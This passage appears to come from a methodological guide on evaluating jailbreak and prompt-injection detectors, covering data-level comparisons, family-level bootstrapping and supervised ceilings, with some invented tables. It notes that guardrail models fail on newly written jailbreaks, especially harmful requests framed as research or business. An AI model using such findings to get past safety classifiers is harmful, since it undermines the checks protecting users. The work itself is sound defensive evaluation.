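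The team should also retune each method separately at each data level, with the same number of attempts and only the data allowed at that level, because a method may need stronger regularisation with 10 attack examples than with 350.

### Methods that can't use attack labels

Some detectors cannot use labelled attacks. The team can enter such a detector's benign-only score in the table, leave its other cells blank, and draw the score as a horizontal line on the plot of detection against the number of attack examples. Each supervised detector's curve then shows how many examples it needs to beat that score.

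Some methods can switch between using labels and working without them if a team changes only the final classifier, as Goibert and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues did in their experiments. A team that does this should report the result as a variant, because a poor score could come from the new classifier rather than the original method.

The table has a dash for logistic regression for the same reason, since a classifier can't learn from one class. The team could add an equally simple baseline that uses only benign data, such as the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt's activations to the average for benign prompts. Otherwise, the only comparison at that level is between the new detector and the older one.

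Doing without attack data is often a merit in itself, as supporters of benign-only detectors argue. The developer doesn't have to collect and label attacks, and attackers can't corrupt the detector by tampering with the examples they submit. But the claim that a detector needs no attack data is different from the claim that it detects more attacks than other methods given the same data, and a paper should support each with its own comparison. In the method-effect outcome, for example, the new detector catches 66% of attacks from held-out families without any attack data, while logistic regression trained on other jailbreaks catches 44%.

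### When attack data are cheap

The results for detectors trained only on benign data hardly matter to some defenders. A company with a popular chatbot may receive new jailbreaks every day and, like Ming and colleagues, generate thousands of training prompts from a few dozen of them.

The team could train each method on 0, 10, 30, 100 and 350 jailbreaks and plot the whole curve, so that each defender can look up the score for the number of jailbreaks it can collect. In the interaction outcome, the curve for logistic regression crosses the new detector's somewhere below 350 jailbreaks. A defender would learn more from the crossing point than from the scores at either end.

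The team should vary the number of attack families as well as the number of prompts, because a detector probably learns less about a new family from a hundred prompts in one family than from a hundred across five. It should count generated variants separately from real examples, since they take different amounts of work to obtain. It should also keep the benign data fixed along the curve, because Tyagi and Heimersheim found that extra benign examples helped most when attack examples were scarcest.

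### Commercial systems

Only the vendor can retrain a commercial system, so the team can't train it on the same data as the other detectors. The team can still test commercial systems, which are the products people actually use. It should list their data access as unknown, put them in a separate part of the table, and draw conclusions about methods only from the detectors it can retrain.

Newly written prompts help here because the vendor can't have trained on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models with public weights on prompts from published datasets and on 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while the accuracy of one IBM model fell by only 6.5 points.

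Young suggests that the guardrails may have been trained on the published prompts. That would explain the drop, but so might a difference between the two sets of prompts. Just over half of the new ones present a harmful request as research or business, which may be harder to recognise. A researcher could separate the two explanations by writing new prompts that use the same tricks as the published ones. If accuracy still fell sharply, earlier exposure to the published prompts would be the more likely cause.

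A new test set may also contain inputs that the detector was not built to flag. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's second classifier had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of harmful and harmless requests. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But ProtectAI built the classifier to detect prompt injections, and JBB-Behaviors contains plainly worded requests. A detector not meant to flag such requests would score zero on them whatever it had memorised. Fomin also found that this classifier caught none of the harmful requests in a different benchmark.

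### Resampling families as well as prompts

In the interaction outcome, logistic regression beats the new detector by 7 points when both train on other jailbreaks. The table breaks this lead down by family, again with invented detection rates in percent.

| Held-out family | New detector | Logistic regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 92 | +2 |
| B | 85 | 88 | +3 |
| C | 40 | 84 | +44 |
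| D | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| E | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| F | 60 | 71 | +11 |
| G | 88 | 83 | −5 |
| H | 42 | 46 | +4 |
| Average | 70 | 77 | +7 |

Both detectors saw the same 800 prompts, so the team can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose logistic regression alone caught 120 prompts and the new detector alone caught 64. They agreed on the rest, so those prompts give no evidence about which is better. If the prompts were independent, the 7-point difference would have a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% interval from about 4 to 10 points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Pairing helps when two systems tend to fail on the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that researchers can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments on language models by combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers.

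McNemar's test, which Young used to compare guardrails, also uses only the prompts where two detectors disagree. Here its statistic is $(120-64)^2/(120+64) = 17.0$, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Prompts in the same family share a trick, so a detector tends to catch or miss many of them together. The 800 prompts therefore contain much less information about new kinds of attack than 800 unrelated prompts would. Most of logistic regression's lead comes from family C, and without that family it leads by only 1.7 points.

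Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this situation. Let $d_{fi}$ be 1 if only logistic regression caught prompt $i$ of family $f$, −1 if only the new detector did, and 0 otherwise. If $\bar d$ is the average over all $n$ prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_f \Big(\sum_i (d_{fi}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds the deviations within each family before squaring, so a family whose prompts all deviate in the same direction counts heavily. In the example, the result is 5.2 points, about three times the earlier figure. Even this is too small with only eight families. The usual corrections for a small number of groups give a 95% interval from −6 to 20 points, so the team can't tell which detector would do better on new families.

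The team needs more families, because collecting more prompts from the same ones would barely help. With ten times as many prompts and the same detection rates, the standard error that treats prompts as independent would shrink to about 0.5 points, but the one from Miller's formula would stay at 5.2.

Resampling, also called the bootstrap, does the same job without a formula and works for measures such as AUROC:

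1. Draw eight families at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Within each drawn family, draw 100 prompts with replacement.
3. Calculate both detectors' scores on exactly those prompts and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

About a third of the draws leave out family C, and in those draws the lead averages 1.7 points. The interval therefore reflects how much the result depends on that family.

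In simulations with texts grouped by author, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that resampling both groups and texts was more accurate than resampling only groups when each group had a moderate number of texts. When each group had just a few texts, resampling both gave intervals that were too wide. The choice of interval formula also matters when the team reports small attack families separately. For a detection rate of 88% on 30 attacks, the textbook formula gives an interval from 76% to almost 100%, while the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 72% to 96%.

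Grouping also has a large effect in real evaluations. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), models attempted 15 tasks five times each, and intervals that treated the attempts as independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

Fomin's results show how misleading a narrow confidence interval can be. The leave-one-dataset-out AUROC on Llama had a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.915, which was narrow because the AUROC was computed over about 105,000 prompts. But the probe's accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, so the interval is almost useless for predicting how the probe would do on another dataset.

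Resampling can also show how fragile a ranking is. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compares several model designs on a set of tasks. One design came first in 52% of resamples of the tasks and another in 42%. With one task removed, the figures were 27% and 67%.

Prompts can be related in more than one way. For example, jailbreaks from different families may contain the same harmful request, so a team could resample requests as well as families. Kale and Vishwanath did something similar by resampling user tasks and attacker tasks independently. Instead of resampling, a team could use a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The US standards institute recommends such models for AI benchmarks in the report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

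Each of these intervals leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Li and colleagues point out that theirs apply to one trained probe and one split of the data, so they don't include variation between training sets. To include it, the team has to retrain every detector on each new draw of training data, using the same draw for all detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues note that their resampling doesn't measure performance on unseen strategies. Resampling families helps with this only if future families vary about as much as the ones in the collection, and a truly new kind of jailbreak may differ more.

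### Reporting a supervised ceiling

The team in the invented study could get a supervised ceiling by training logistic regression on half of each family's prompts, testing it on the other half, and then swapping the halves. Suppose this version catches 94% of attacks, compared with 77% when it trains only on other families. The 17-point gap is an estimate of how much that classifier gains from training on examples of the tested family.

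The team should put the ceiling in a separate row, state which labels it used, and leave it out of the ranking. They should still test it on the same prompts and at the same false-positive rate as the other detectors. Two papers from November 2026 label their supervised models as references rather than competing detectors, but both also show how a ceiling can mislead.

*TRACE* (Johns, 2026) learns from benign graphs of computer activity to detect intrusions. Johns compares it with GraphCL, another benign-only method, and with a supervised neural network, the paper's "label-rich reference". Johns says that the supervised network isn't a matched baseline because it trains on attack labels, and that TRACE also uses labelled attacks to set its threshold. The table gives F1 scores.

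| Dataset | Supervised reference | TRACE | GraphCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | 0.963 | 0.923 | 0.450 |
| GraSec-IoT | 0.994 | 0.790 | 0.975 |
| Unicorn Wget | 0.367 | 0.583 | 0.203 |

TRACE's apparent lead over the supervised reference network on Unicorn Wget is hard to interpret because Johns tested them on different splits of the data, and the share of attacks seems to have differed too. TRACE's test sets were balanced. The supervised network was 86.7% accurate despite catching only 26.7% of attacks. At that detection rate, its accuracy on a balanced test set couldn't have exceeded about 63%, so attacks must have been a minority in its test set.

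This matters because F1 rises with the share of attacks in the test set. Flagging every graph in a balanced test gives an F1 of 0.667, higher than TRACE's 0.583 on Unicorn Wget, where its accuracy was only 51.5%. On StreamSpot, the supervised network's scores imply that about one in six of its test graphs were attacks. With that share, TRACE's F1 would be about 0.71 instead of 0.923, still well ahead of GraphCL but much further below the reference.

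Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, rank security alerts at a telecommunications company so that analysts can look at the most serious ones. They include a logistic regression trained on the analysts' verdicts. They call it a "label-oracle upper bound" and say it is not for deployment. Its AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.713 for an isolation forest and 0.715 for an autoencoder.

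The logistic regression, the supposed upper bound, did worst of the three methods on another measure. In the 32 groups of similar alerts that each method ranked highest, 8.8% of the alerts were benign for the logistic regression, 4.1% for the isolation forest and 0.7% for the autoencoder. A classifier trained for overall accuracy doesn't necessarily do best at the top of its ranking, so "reference" would be a safer name than "upper bound".

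The AUROC of 0.798 is also suspiciously low. Ghifiardi and Rachman report that one of the classifier's seven inputs, the alert's category, ranks the alerts with an AUROC of 0.995 alone. A well-trained logistic regression could have scored about as high by relying on that input. The low ceiling probably reflects a problem with training or reporting, and it makes the two methods without attack labels look closer to the best possible result than they are. A team can catch such an error by checking that its ceiling does at least as well as its best single input.
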